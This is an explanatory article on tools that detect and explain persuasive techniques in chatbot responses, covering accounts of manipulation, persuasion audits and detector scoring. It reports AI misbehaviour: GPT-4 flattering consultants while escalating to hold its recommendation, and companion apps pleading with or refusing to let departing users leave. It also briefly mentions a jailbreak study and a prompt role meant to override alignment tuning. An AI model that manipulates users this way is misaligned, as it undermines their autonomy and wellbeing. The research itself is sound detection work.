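# Tools that detect and explain persuasive techniques in language model responses

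## What counts as a persuasive technique, and what a flag is meant to do

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and a chatbot's reply to a user is the model's response. People ask chatbots medical, financial and political questions, and some researchers now build tools that scan the responses and mark passages that could push the reader towards a conclusion. A persuasive technique, such as a fear appeal or an appeal to expert opinion, is a specific way of wording, selecting or ordering content that can move a reader towards a belief or an action. A flag is a notice to the reader that a response, or part of it, contains a named technique.

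In a hypothetical case, a patient with high cholesterol asks a chatbot about starting a statin, a drug that lowers it. The chatbot answers, "Most cardiologists agree that someone in your position should start. The drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a third. Waiting is a gamble." Nobody told the chatbot to persuade the patient, but each of these three sentences pushes the patient toward starting the drug, which may be good advice.

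### Why a response can persuade unasked

Language models are trained on human writing, much of it advice, advertising and argument, and they learn the habits of those genres along with the facts. Developers then train them further, partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may well prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) use the title term for the resulting behaviour, in which persuasive techniques appear in everyday conversations that do not call for persuasion.

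Writers cannot avoid some framing, which means presenting the same facts so that one aspect or conclusion stands out. A surgeon describing an operation has to give a survival rate or a fatality rate, and if she gives both, one comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with "90% survival" than one with "10% fatality", although the two figures describe the same operation. Some defenders of such nudges argue that, since some framing is inevitable, choosing a frame on purpose cannot be manipulative. In the entry's counterexample, passengers in a packed subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. So a flagging tool cannot sensibly require responses to have no framing,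 but it can name the frame and show the reader another one.

### How persuasive models are

Whether language models persuade better than people depends a good deal on which models are tested. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared persuasion by a model with persuasion by a person. It found practically no difference, with a gap of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). However, results varied across the studies far more than chance would explain, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single fixed message instead of a conversation. Conversation appeared more effective once the analysis accounted for model and topic, but the researchers warn that twelve data points are too few for such a complex analysis.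 Their search closed in May 2025, and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Newer models in live conversation do much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026 and since revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human, and rated it again. Models moved them 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In a separate experiment with real money, a model increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. Five to ten months later, the models'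 effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving after about four and a half months.

When the researchers held a model to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over debaters they had coached fell to zero. The constraint also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, persuasive effect was closely related to the number of claims, more so than to the number of accurate claims. Thirteen averages cannot prove that making more claims causes more persuasion, and the researchers leave open whether each claim adds something or a long list simply looks like a strong case. But if the number of claims accounts for much of the effect, part of the influence is not in any particular phrase that a tool could underline. Participants' sense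 that their partner had made things up also had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation.

The researchers in these experiments told the models to persuade, as did those in much of the wider literature on political persuasion. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is probably the largest study in that literature, with 19 models and over 76,000 participants. Such results show what models can do on request, but not what they do when a patient asks about a statin.

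### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Hölbling and colleagues define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. This is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it is far from clear that a model intends anything. Defining techniques by their form, as phrasing that can influence a reader, avoids this question and means that flagging one is not an accusation.

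Informing, by contrast, means giving someone the facts that bear on a question without steering them towards an answer. An informing version of the statin answer might read: "Of 100 people like you, about six will have a heart attack in the next ten years; if all of them took the drug, it would be about four." (These figures are also invented.) A drop from six to four is a cut of one third, so this is the same fact as in the original answer, but many readers will find it much less stirring. The boundary between informing and persuading is soft, because information also persuades, and evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that it does so very well. The informing version leaves out the recommendation and the figure chosen to support it.

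Manipulation is especially hard to define. Philosophers usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and with coercion, which works by force or threat. But some influence fits neither category and still isn't manipulation. Hardly anyone would call it manipulation to dress up for a job interview, for example. Several accounts try to say what distinguishes manipulation, and a tool would flag quite different things depending on which account it followed.

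**Hidden influence.** Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define manipulation as influencing people in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On this account, a tool should reveal what is hidden, and Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what that is. If it is the intended outcome, the user needs to know what the chatbot is trying to get people to believe or do. If it is the psychological mechanism, the user needs technique flags. If it is the origin of the text, a label reading "written by AI" would be enough.

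One objection to defining manipulation as hidden is that plenty of it is in plain view, such as nagging, guilt trips, and subscriptions that are obviously tedious to cancel. Another is that plenty of mental processing goes on outside awareness without anybody being wronged. Klenk adds a moral objection that applies directly to flagging tools. If manipulation is hidden by definition, exposing it ends it, so the people targeted have to defend themselves by getting better at spotting tricks, while whoever built the system carries on as before.

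**Influence that bypasses reason.** On this definition, influence is manipulative if it works without the target's rational deliberation. A tool based on it would flag appeals to fear and guilt, flattery, and mental shortcuts such as deferring to authority. If the definition is read literally, the tool would flag almost nothing, since only something like hypnosis or subliminal advertising skips deliberation altogether. A looser reading would flag far too many legitimate appeals. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs appeal to feeling, and most people think them fair. The tool would also flag "most cardiologists agree", though a patient without medical training is often sensible to rely on expert opinion. Some emotional appeals could be counted as rational, but the tool would then need a way to tell which ones, which is the problem the definition was meant to solve.

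**The Indifference View.** Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation by how the means of influence are chosen rather than by the words used. On his view, influence is manipulative when it aims at a particular goal and the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. In a case he takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician offers voters sound arguments purely because she calculates that they will win the election. She is manipulating voters on this view, even if each argument is excellent. The definition also covers systems without intentions, such as a video recommender whose function is to hold attention, because showing people good reasons to watch plays no part in what it selects.

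This definition suits software better than those that require an intention to trick someone, but it is hard to apply with a classifier that sees only the text. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which may belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. He doubts that anyone can reliably tell the two apart without knowing why the speaker chose those words. To flag manipulation in his sense, a tool would need evidence about how the response was produced, such as the operator's instructions or what the training rewarded. As a possible test, he suggests comparing the means actually chosen with those that someone aiming to reveal reasons would have chosen. For the statin answer, one might ask whether such a person would have left out the "six in 100".

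Klenk acknowledges that his view needs a fuller account of what revealing reasons involves, and that it risks branding generative AI systems in general as manipulative. For example, developers might train a chatbot on users' approval. Users presumably approve of answers partly for their good reasons and partly for their pleasant tone, and the view leaves unclear how much of that approval must be due to tone for an answer to be manipulative. Still, the view seems right about the limits of reading text. A detector (any system that takes a response and returns the techniques it finds) can justify the flag "fear appeal" from the words alone, but not the flag "manipulation".

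### Three ways of sorting techniques

Studying detection requires a list of labels for persuasive techniques, and three such lists are in common use. The oldest goes back to Aristotle and sorts appeals by whether they rely on logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.

Research on propaganda supplies a set of six strategy families, a family being a broad group of related techniques. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, use it to predict which of two Reddit comments changed someone's mind, and they define the families as follows:

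- *Attack on reputation* goes after a person or group instead of the topic.
- *Justification* backs a statement with an explanation or appeal.
- *Simplification* makes a problem's causes, consequences or choices look simpler than they are.
- *Distraction* pulls attention off the main topic.
- *Call* urges the reader to act or think in a certain way.
- *Manipulative wording* covers loaded, confusing or exaggerated language. The label describes vocabulary, and it settles nothing about manipulation in any of the philosophical senses.

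The most detailed list comes from Zeng and colleagues (2024), who compiled 40 techniques in 15 families for *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, a study of how people might talk models out of their safety rules. Poungpeth and colleagues turned the same list on the models' own answers. Marking the invented statin answer by hand under all three gives this:

| Words in the answer | Logic, emotion, credibility | Six families | Zeng and colleagues' list |
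|---|---|---|---|
| "Most cardiologists agree" | Credibility | Justification | Expert endorsement, or social proof |
| "cuts the risk of a heart attack by a third" | Logic | Justification | Evidence-based persuasion; framing |
| "Waiting is a gamble" | Emotion | Manipulative wording, perhaps also simplification | Negative emotion appeal, perhaps also time pressure |

Only the longest list has a natural place for a true number stated in its more impressive form, which is arguably the most important feature of the answer. The six families put that number under justification, along with every other claim that comes with support, so a tool that flagged justification would routinely flag good medical explanations. But the longest list has categories that overlap. "Most cardiologists agree" cites both experts and a majority, so either label is defensible.

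### From detection to the reader's decision

A flagging tool works in stages and can fail at any of them. It first *detects* that the statin answer contains, for example, a fear appeal. It then *locates* the span, the exact words that make the appeal, which here are "Waiting is a gamble". Next it *explains* the flag with a rationale, a written reason such as "this presents delay as a danger without saying how large the danger is". It *displays* the result, perhaps as a highlight or a note in the margin. The last stage is the *reader's decision*, when the patient takes the drug, declines it, or asks the doctor how risky it is to wait six months.

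The hope behind the last stage has a basis in psychology. Under the persuasion knowledge model, which Hölbling and colleagues summarise, people who recognise a message as an attempt to persuade may resist or reinterpret it. For instance, followers who learn that an influencer was paid for a recommendation may start to question it. A flag is meant to prompt that recognition. Resisting is not always the right reaction, though. A patient who needs a statin gains nothing by refusing one because the answer contained a fear appeal.

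### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 sentences, of which 100 contain a fear appeal. It flags 80 sentences and is right about 60 of them.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Medical writers call the same quantity positive predictive value. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the detector catches, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. A detector can buy either at the expense of the other, by flagging only the blatant cases or by flagging nearly everything, and for that reason many studies report *F1*, which combines the two:

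F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is about 0.67. The formula punishes imbalance: a detector with perfect recall and 10% precision scores only 0.18.

Many detectors give each sentence a score and let someone else choose the threshold for flagging it. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate sentences with the technique from those without it, whatever the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sentence with the technique scores higher than a randomly chosen sentence without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike AUROC, precision depends heavily on how common the technique is. If only 10 of the 1,000 sentences contained a fear appeal, the same detector, with the same recall and false alarm rate, would catch 6 of them and raise about 22 false alarms, and its precision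 would fall from 75% to roughly 21%.

All of these numbers are calculated by treating a set of labels, usually from human annotators, as correct. Researchers measure how well the annotators agree with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If annotators are evenly split between "expert endorsement" and "social proof", a detector can be marked wrong for an answer that half of them would have given.

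## How often ordinary responses contain persuasive techniques

In April 2026, Poungpeth and colleagues published a count of persuasive techniques in chatbot responses to people who had not asked for persuasion. Of the 7,657 chatbot messages they labelled, 7,654 contained at least one technique. A tool that flagged every technique would therefore flag almost every response.

### The Spontaneous Persuasion audit

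The researchers took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, which covered marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations of how things work. They rewrote each post as a one-sentence question, such as why gluten troubles so many people today when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing, correcting the chatbot or telling anecdotes, until it judged that the user had the information they wanted.

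GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 each wrote the chatbot's side of the conversation for every combination of question and style. They did this twice, once with only an instruction to write the next reply and once with an instruction to convince the user, for a total of 40 × 15 × 5 × 2 = 6,000 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was then used as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label text from another model or a person. It could label each turn with up to three techniques from the list of 40 by Zeng and colleagues.

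Under the bare instruction, logical appeal was the most common technique, appearing in 68.9% of turns, followed by framing at 34.3%. The next most common were reflective thinking (inviting users to think through their own situation), encouragement, evidence-based persuasion and positive emotion appeals. Of the 40 techniques, 35 appeared at least once.

The label "logical appeal" is broad. In one worked example from the judge's instructions, a chatbot explains that nicotine patches help people quit smoking by delivering a lower dose without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes, so the body can adjust gradually. The example labels this a logical appeal because the speaker reasons step by step. By that standard, any competent explanation of how something works contains a persuasive technique, so it makes sense that the rate was highest, at 82.0%, in the forum where people ask for explanations.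 The instructions let the judge answer that a turn has no techniques, but none of the three worked examples shows such a turn.

Definitions of persuasion that require intention, like the one in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), would exclude much of this. Poungpeth and colleagues drop that requirement because they want to study persuasion that nobody requested. But without it, a persuasive explanation is hard to distinguish from any other explanation. They also caution that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message is persuasive. The 99.96% therefore seems to reflect mainly how much ordinary helpful writing falls under the 40 labels, and it does not measure the share of responses that push people towards something.

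### What changes the mix of techniques

The techniques varied by topic. In mental health conversations, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of turns, compared with 19.6% across all topics. Affirmation, compliments and alliance building (language that puts the chatbot and the user on the same side) were also more common there, and logical appeal was much rarer. The researchers call this arguably appropriate but worry that so much encouragement could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeing a professional.

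The models also had distinct habits. The table shows the techniques that each used more often than the five models did on average.

| Model | Difference from the average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Logical appeal +9.2; evidence-based persuasion +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | Framing +8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reciprocity +7.5; reflective thinking +6.9 |
| Qwen3 | Positive emotion appeal +11.1; affirmation +7.3; encouragement +5.4 |

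Qwen3 gave noticeably more affirmation than Claude Sonnet 4 in response to requests for emotional support. The researchers take this as evidence that training shapes persuasive habits, which seems right, but it also means that the figures may not apply to newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the judge and one of the five models, so it labelled its own writing in a fifth of the conversations.

The user's style made less difference. Compliments became more common when users told anecdotes (up 16.4 points), and evidence-based persuasion became more common when they asked factual questions (up 11.8 points), but the number of techniques per turn hardly changed. It couldn't have changed much, because the judge could name at most three, even if a reply contained more.

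For comparison with humans, the researchers collected 372 of the most upvoted comments under the same Reddit posts. Only 63.4% of these contained a technique. Logical appeal appeared in 22.6% of them, about a third of the models' rate. The commenters used negative emotion appeals more often than the models did (by 10.3 percentage points), as well as personal testimony from non-experts (by 7.8 points), and only the commenters made threats. Length may explain part of the gap, because the audit compared whole turns with whole comments, and a chatbot's several paragraphs have more room for techniques than a one-line Reddit comment.

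When the researchers told the models to persuade, logical appeal rose to 77.4% of turns and framing rose 18.4 points to just over half. Reflective thinking, which invites the user to think the matter over, dropped from about 21% to 3.7%, and a tool that only looks for techniques present in the text would miss this loss. The researchers conclude that deliberate persuasion by models bears little resemblance to spontaneous persuasion. This seems too strong, because the same two techniques were the most common in both conditions, in the same order. The goal of persuading also may not account for the whole change, because the persuasive prompt gave the model the role of an expert in simplifying information and asked it to attend to tone and structure.

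The audit has two larger limits. Its users were language models, which may vent or argue quite differently from people. Its bare instruction also asked each model to write the next response that an "AI" would make in a transcript, so the replies may partly reflect what the models learned about how chatbots talk. Commercial products run with their developers' own instructions, and real users bring their own histories. The labels are also uncertain, because the judge's precision was only 58.3% against a small set of hand-labelled replies.

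### When professionals challenge an answer

The simulated users who argued with the chatbot or corrected it got much the same mix of techniques as everyone else. Randazzo and colleagues found a different pattern among real professionals using an older model. Their paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, examines what happened when employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, questioned answers from GPT-4. That model dates from 2023, so the findings are weak evidence about current systems, but they describe a pattern that a tool might need to detect.

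The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers saw GPT-4's replies escalate in three steps. When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support it. When the consultant questioned it further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort and transparency, but kept the same recommendation. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 mixed claims of credibility, logical argument and rapport, and the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch. The researchers named this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the replies included large amounts of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested.

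Summaries of the study give different counts, but they mostly fit together. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244 consultants, apparently everyone in the study, while Walsh's 72 are those who tried to validate GPT-4's output by checking or disputing it. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a Skills4Good AI newsletter issue and a weaker source than the others, counts 132 validation attempts. Walsh also mentions 4,339 prompts and seems to attribute them all to the 72, or about 60 each. If they came from all 244 consultants, the average would be about 18, which seems more plausible for a single business case.

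The 132 attempts average fewer than two per person, but reaching the third step of an escalation takes several challenges from the same person. Unless each "attempt" was a run of several messages, the evidence for the last step must come from few conversations.

Downes (2026), a commentator on learning technology, finds the behaviour unremarkable. He thinks models imitate people, who tend to defend their answers when told to validate them, as a business student might in front of a professor. He also doubts that the task has a correct answer. This matters because, if GPT-4's recommendation was reasonable, giving more evidence for it was a good reply to a consultant who asked for justification. Walsh does describe the model pushing wrong suggestions, so the researchers evidently had a right answer in mind, but experts can disagree about business recommendations.

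Downes's objection is stronger against the researchers' explanation of GPT-4's replies than against their description of them. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, argues that GPT-4's design favours "adoption and stickiness" over users' independent judgement. Chat logs can't show this, because training on people's ratings could produce apologetic and confident replies even if no developer wanted the model to win arguments.

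But the pattern described is a problem for detectors even if Downes is right about its cause. An apology and a restated recommendation are each harmless on their own, but they become a problem when the apology sounds like a concession and leads straight back to the original conclusion. To catch this, a detector has to compare the recommendation before and after the challenge, whereas the audit's judge labelled one turn at a time. This and the cap of three labels may partly explain why the audit found that arguing had so little effect.

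### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or emotional support. Many earn money through subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, which gives their makers a financial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

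Researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. A language model wrote the user's side of the small talk, and the researchers picked each goodbye at random from a prepared set, although the paper's abstract describes the farewells as real. The apps' replies were genuine. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) contained at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The rates were 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies contained such a tactic.

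The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user with questions, or hinted at something worth staying for. About one in eight described holding the user back, sometimes physically. A detector has better evidence than usual in these cases, because the user has just said they are leaving and the reply works against that.

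It's less clear how far the commercial motive explains the differences between apps. Chai carries advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika, which carries none, had more than twice that rate. One well-behaved wellness app is also too few for a firm comparison. Users create most of Character.ai's characters, so some possessive goodbyes may come from characters written to be possessive. msg global's *Manipulative Tactics of AI Chatbots* reports De Freitas's caution that companies may not always realise their chatbots use these tactics. Companies benefit from the extra time users spend either way, and Klenk's account of manipulation doesn't require anyone to have intended the result.

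To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion's reply varied by group, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| A hint at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
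| A refusal to let the user go | 63 | 1.59 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| A complaint about leaving so early | 43 | 0.98 |
| A plea not to leave | 42 | 0.93 |

The paper's headline figure, that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times, evidently refers to the number of messages, because the time people stayed rose only about sixfold. Some of the effect may come from the study's design, since the friendly farewell ends the conversation, whereas a person who reads that Jessie has one more thing to say must write back to find out what it is. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

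Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but the researchers found no role for enjoyment. The hint did not depend on a relationship. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated it without chatting. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The plea and the refusal also made them much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The hint, which had kept people longest in the earlier experiment, did not detectably increase either inclination.

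### Which techniques a tool should flag

Based on the audit's figures, a tool that flagged any persuasive technique would flag all but roughly one response in 2,500. Readers would learn almost nothing from the flag, and they would presumably soon ignore it. A useful tool therefore has to leave most techniques unmarked.

Logical appeal is the easiest technique to drop, since few readers need a warning that an explanation contains reasons. Framing is harder to drop because a tool that ignored it would miss the "by a third" in the statin answer, but flagging a third of all responses would still be a lot. One option is to flag a frame only when the response leaves out a plainer version of the same fact. The tool would then have to detect what is missing as well as recognise the technique.

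A designer might instead flag only techniques that are rare in chatbot responses, such as threats and time pressure. Readers would notice those flags, but the tool would miss most of the influence people encounter. Users' complaints are also an unreliable guide to what to flag, because the tactic that held people longest in the companion experiment provoked no detectable backlash. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an interview study, found that people sometimes saw a chatbot's dark patterns (manipulative design) as ordinary assistance.

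Context seems a better basis for choosing which techniques to flag. "One more thing" is harmless in the middle of a conversation, but right after the user says goodbye, it is a way of keeping them in the app. Encouragement may help an anxious student, but a tool should probably flag it when the user says they plan to stop taking medication. Some of the relevant context lies outside the conversation, such as whether the operator earns money from a particular answer, as with hidden advertising.

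For the patient considering a statin, a selective tool might ignore "Most cardiologists agree" but flag "by a third", because the answer gives no baseline, and "Waiting is a gamble", because the patient is deciding whether to wait. Another designer could reasonably flag "Most cardiologists agree" too, because the answer names no source. A more accurate detector would not settle this disagreement, because both designers agree on which techniques are in the text.

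## Labelling techniques in the text of a response

Some detectors of persuasive techniques are small models that researchers train on passages people have labelled. Others are LLM judges, general-purpose language models that receive definitions of the techniques and answer questions about a text. Both approaches draw heavily on research on propaganda in the news, and most of the published scores still come from tests on news and political debate.

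### Training a classifier on labelled passages

Much of this research developed around shared tasks, in which organisers publish labelled texts and teams compete to predict the labels of texts they haven't seen. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. In 2020, SemEval, a workshop series on evaluating language software, ran a task on English news articles with 18 techniques. Its 2023 task used about 1,700 articles in six languages, with 23 techniques grouped into the six families, from attack on reputation to manipulative wording. Other tasks covered memes, diplomats' tweets and parliamentary debates.

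The lists of techniques suit the texts they were drawn from. They include flag-waving (appeals to patriotism) and whataboutism (answering criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy), but not encouragement or affirmation, which Poungpeth and colleagues found throughout chatbots' mental health conversations.

The standard detector for such tasks is a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a language model that reads a passage and turns each word fragment into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. To make a detector, researchers give the encoder one output per technique and show it sentences that people have labelled. The encoder scores each sentence for every technique, and a training program adjusts the model slightly to bring the scores closer to the human labels. Piskorski and colleagues went through their training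 sentences 60 times, kept the version that did best on a second set of sentences, and tested it on a third. If the tool must also mark the exact words that use a technique, the encoder labels each word fragment as at the beginning of a technique, inside one, or outside any.

A fine-tuned encoder labels text without giving reasons, and it may do badly on texts unlike those it was trained on. In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well one generalises on a related task, telling disinformation from credible news. They fine-tuned BERT on about 40,000 texts and tested it on articles from new sources, published in 2024 or later. BERT's F1 was 0.485, while language models with no training for the task scored between 0.649 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.808 (GPT-4o mini). The researchers did little to optimise BERT, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated.

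Fine-tuned encoders can outperform LLMs, however, when the test texts resemble the training texts. *From Detection to Explanation* (Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) cites work on 8,000 Arabic news paragraphs in which GPT-4 could tell whether a paragraph contained propaganda but struggled to assign the specific techniques. Fine-tuned encoders did better at that kind of task. But chatbots write about many subjects, and large labelled collections of their responses are hard to find, which is probably why the studies of AI conversations described below use LLM judges.

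### Prompting a language model with definitions

An LLM judge needs no labelled examples, although researchers need some to check it. Modzelewski and colleagues' method, PCoT (Persuasion-Augmented Chain of Thought), shows how one works. Its final purpose is to detect disinformation, but its first step is a detector for the six strategy families. The prompt for that step has four parts:

- a role for the model to play, which sets the context and is supposed to override the model's alignment tuning (the training that shapes how it behaves);
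- background knowledge, consisting of a definition of persuasive text, a definition of each family, and definitions of the techniques within each family;
- instructions on what to decide and how to format the answer;
- the text itself.

The model returns a Yes or No for each family, with an explanation. For the statin answer, it might return Yes for justification, because the answer cites the opinion of most cardiologists to support its recommendation, and No for distraction, because every sentence is about the drug. Software can read this output directly because the model always uses the same structure.

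To choose the wording, the researchers tried several prompts on 536 English news articles from SemEval 2023 and averaged the results over five models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt that only named the families scored 0.664. Adding all the definitions raised this to 0.722. Splitting the same definitions into six prompts, one per family, gave a score of 0.689.

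The researchers conclude that a single prompt works better than separate ones, but nearly three quarters of its advantage came from one family, distraction, where it scored 0.71 and the separate prompts scored 0.48. The separate prompts scored slightly higher for justification and calls to action. Perhaps a model that looks only for distraction applies the label too readily, whereas one given all six families can assign the passage to another. Labruna and colleagues nevertheless chose separate prompts, to reduce interference between the families. They were trying to predict which argument would change someone's mind, so their results don't show which arrangement produces more accurate labels.

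The 0.722 is a micro F1, which pools individual decisions instead of averaging the families' scores. If the researchers counted correct No answers as well as correct Yes answers, micro F1 equals accuracy, and a model can score well on a rare family by usually answering No.

Modzelewski and colleagues then ran the detector on their disinformation datasets. On average, the five models found at least one family in 92% of the disinformation, but also in 72% of the credible texts. Justification and calls to action were about equally common in both. So even correct labels are weak evidence that a text is misleading.

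### Locating the exact words

Readers need to know which words a label refers to, so a label for a whole article or response is of limited use. Encoders can label individual fragments, but general-purpose language models do this poorly. Markiewicz and colleagues therefore asked their models to quote the relevant sentences exactly. A tool built this way can search for the quotation in the original text and highlight it, although the search may fail if the model has changed a word.

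Researchers score a model's span by how much it overlaps with one a person marked. Suppose a response contains the sentence "Waiting six months would be a gamble with your life, doctors warn." A human annotator marks the ten words before the comma as a fear appeal, and a model marks the last eight, from "be" to "warn". The two spans share six words and together cover twelve.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
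|---|---|---|
| Precision | shared words / words the model marked = 6 / 8 | 0.75 |
| Recall | shared words / words the human marked = 6 / 10 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × shared words / (model's words + human's words) = 12 / 18 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | shared words / words that either marked = 6 / 12 | 0.50 |

Intersection over union (IoU) contains the same information as F1 but gives lower numbers. For a single comparison, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.50 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67. A study that reports F1 can therefore look better than one that reports IoU, even if its labelling is no more accurate.

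Markiewicz and colleagues count characters instead of words, which gives long words more weight. Overlap also doesn't measure how useful a highlight is. If a person marked "Waiting is a gamble" in the statin answer and a model marked only "gamble", the model would have perfect precision, but its recall would be 6 characters out of 19 and its F1 would be 0.48. A reader who saw only "gamble" highlighted would probably still understand why it was flagged.

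### Why naming is harder than locating

Markiewicz and colleagues tested six models on both tasks, using 238 short dialogues in Polish. They looked for 11 emotional techniques, including fear, guilt, shame and anticipatory regret (warning people that they will be sorry later). One of the less familiar techniques is the emotional see-saw. In the researchers' example, a teacher tells a student that he has failed an exam, then says the grade was a mistake and he has passed, and then asks him to help organise the papers.

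Eleven annotators who had taken courses in social influence marked the sentences containing each technique, with two annotators per dialogue. One of three psychologists then checked each dialogue, corrected the markings and added any that were missing.

The models first received the list of techniques and had to identify which ones a dialogue contained and explain why. For each technique a model identified correctly, the researchers then gave the model the definition and an example, and asked it to quote the sentences where the technique occurred. The combined score gives a model zero for quotation on any technique it failed to identify.

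The last column of the table is a rough check on the combined score. It is the model's recall in the first step (the share of techniques it found) multiplied by its F1 for locating them.

| Model | F1 for naming the technique | F1 for locating a correctly named technique | F1 for both steps, as published | Rough check on both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.382 | 0.631 | 0.276 | 0.21 |
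| GPT-4o | 0.220 | 0.666 | 0.145 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.509 | 0.142 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.088 | 0.552 | 0.042 | 0.03 |
| o3 | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.083 | 0.31 |
| o4-mini | 0.485 | 0.616 | 0.201 | 0.31 |

Most failures came in the first step. GPT-4o had the best score for locating techniques, but it found only 15% of them, and about half of those it named were wrong. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering, each found about half of the techniques present. A tool built on these models would miss many techniques, but when it named one correctly, it would usually highlight roughly the right sentence.

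The combined score for o3 is unexpectedly low. It was the best model at naming techniques and the second best at locating them, yet its published score for both steps together is 0.083, behind every model except Mixtral. For the four models other than o3 and o4-mini, the published score is 20% to 45% above the value from the rough check. The researchers may have averaged the two steps differently, for example by giving common techniques more weight in the combined score. For o3, however, the published score is only about a quarter of the value from the check.

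A difference in averaging could explain this only if o3 had missed most of the common techniques, such as fear and guilt, but caught nearly all of the rare ones, which seems unlikely. Markiewicz and colleagues do not explain the drop. Their list of contributions mentions four models instead of six, and their count of detections leaves out o3 and o4-mini, which suggests that they added these two later. They may have made a mistake when combining the two batches of results, but this is a guess. Until someone recalculates the figure, 0.083 is poor evidence that o3 is a bad detector, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first place on the combined task is doubtful.

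Other features of the test make its scores higher than a working tool's would be. The researchers left out every dialogue in which no model had correctly named a technique. All the remaining dialogues contained a technique, so the test can't measure how often a model would flag a harmless dialogue. The annotators also marked whole sentences, which are easier to pick out than a phrase such as "by a third".

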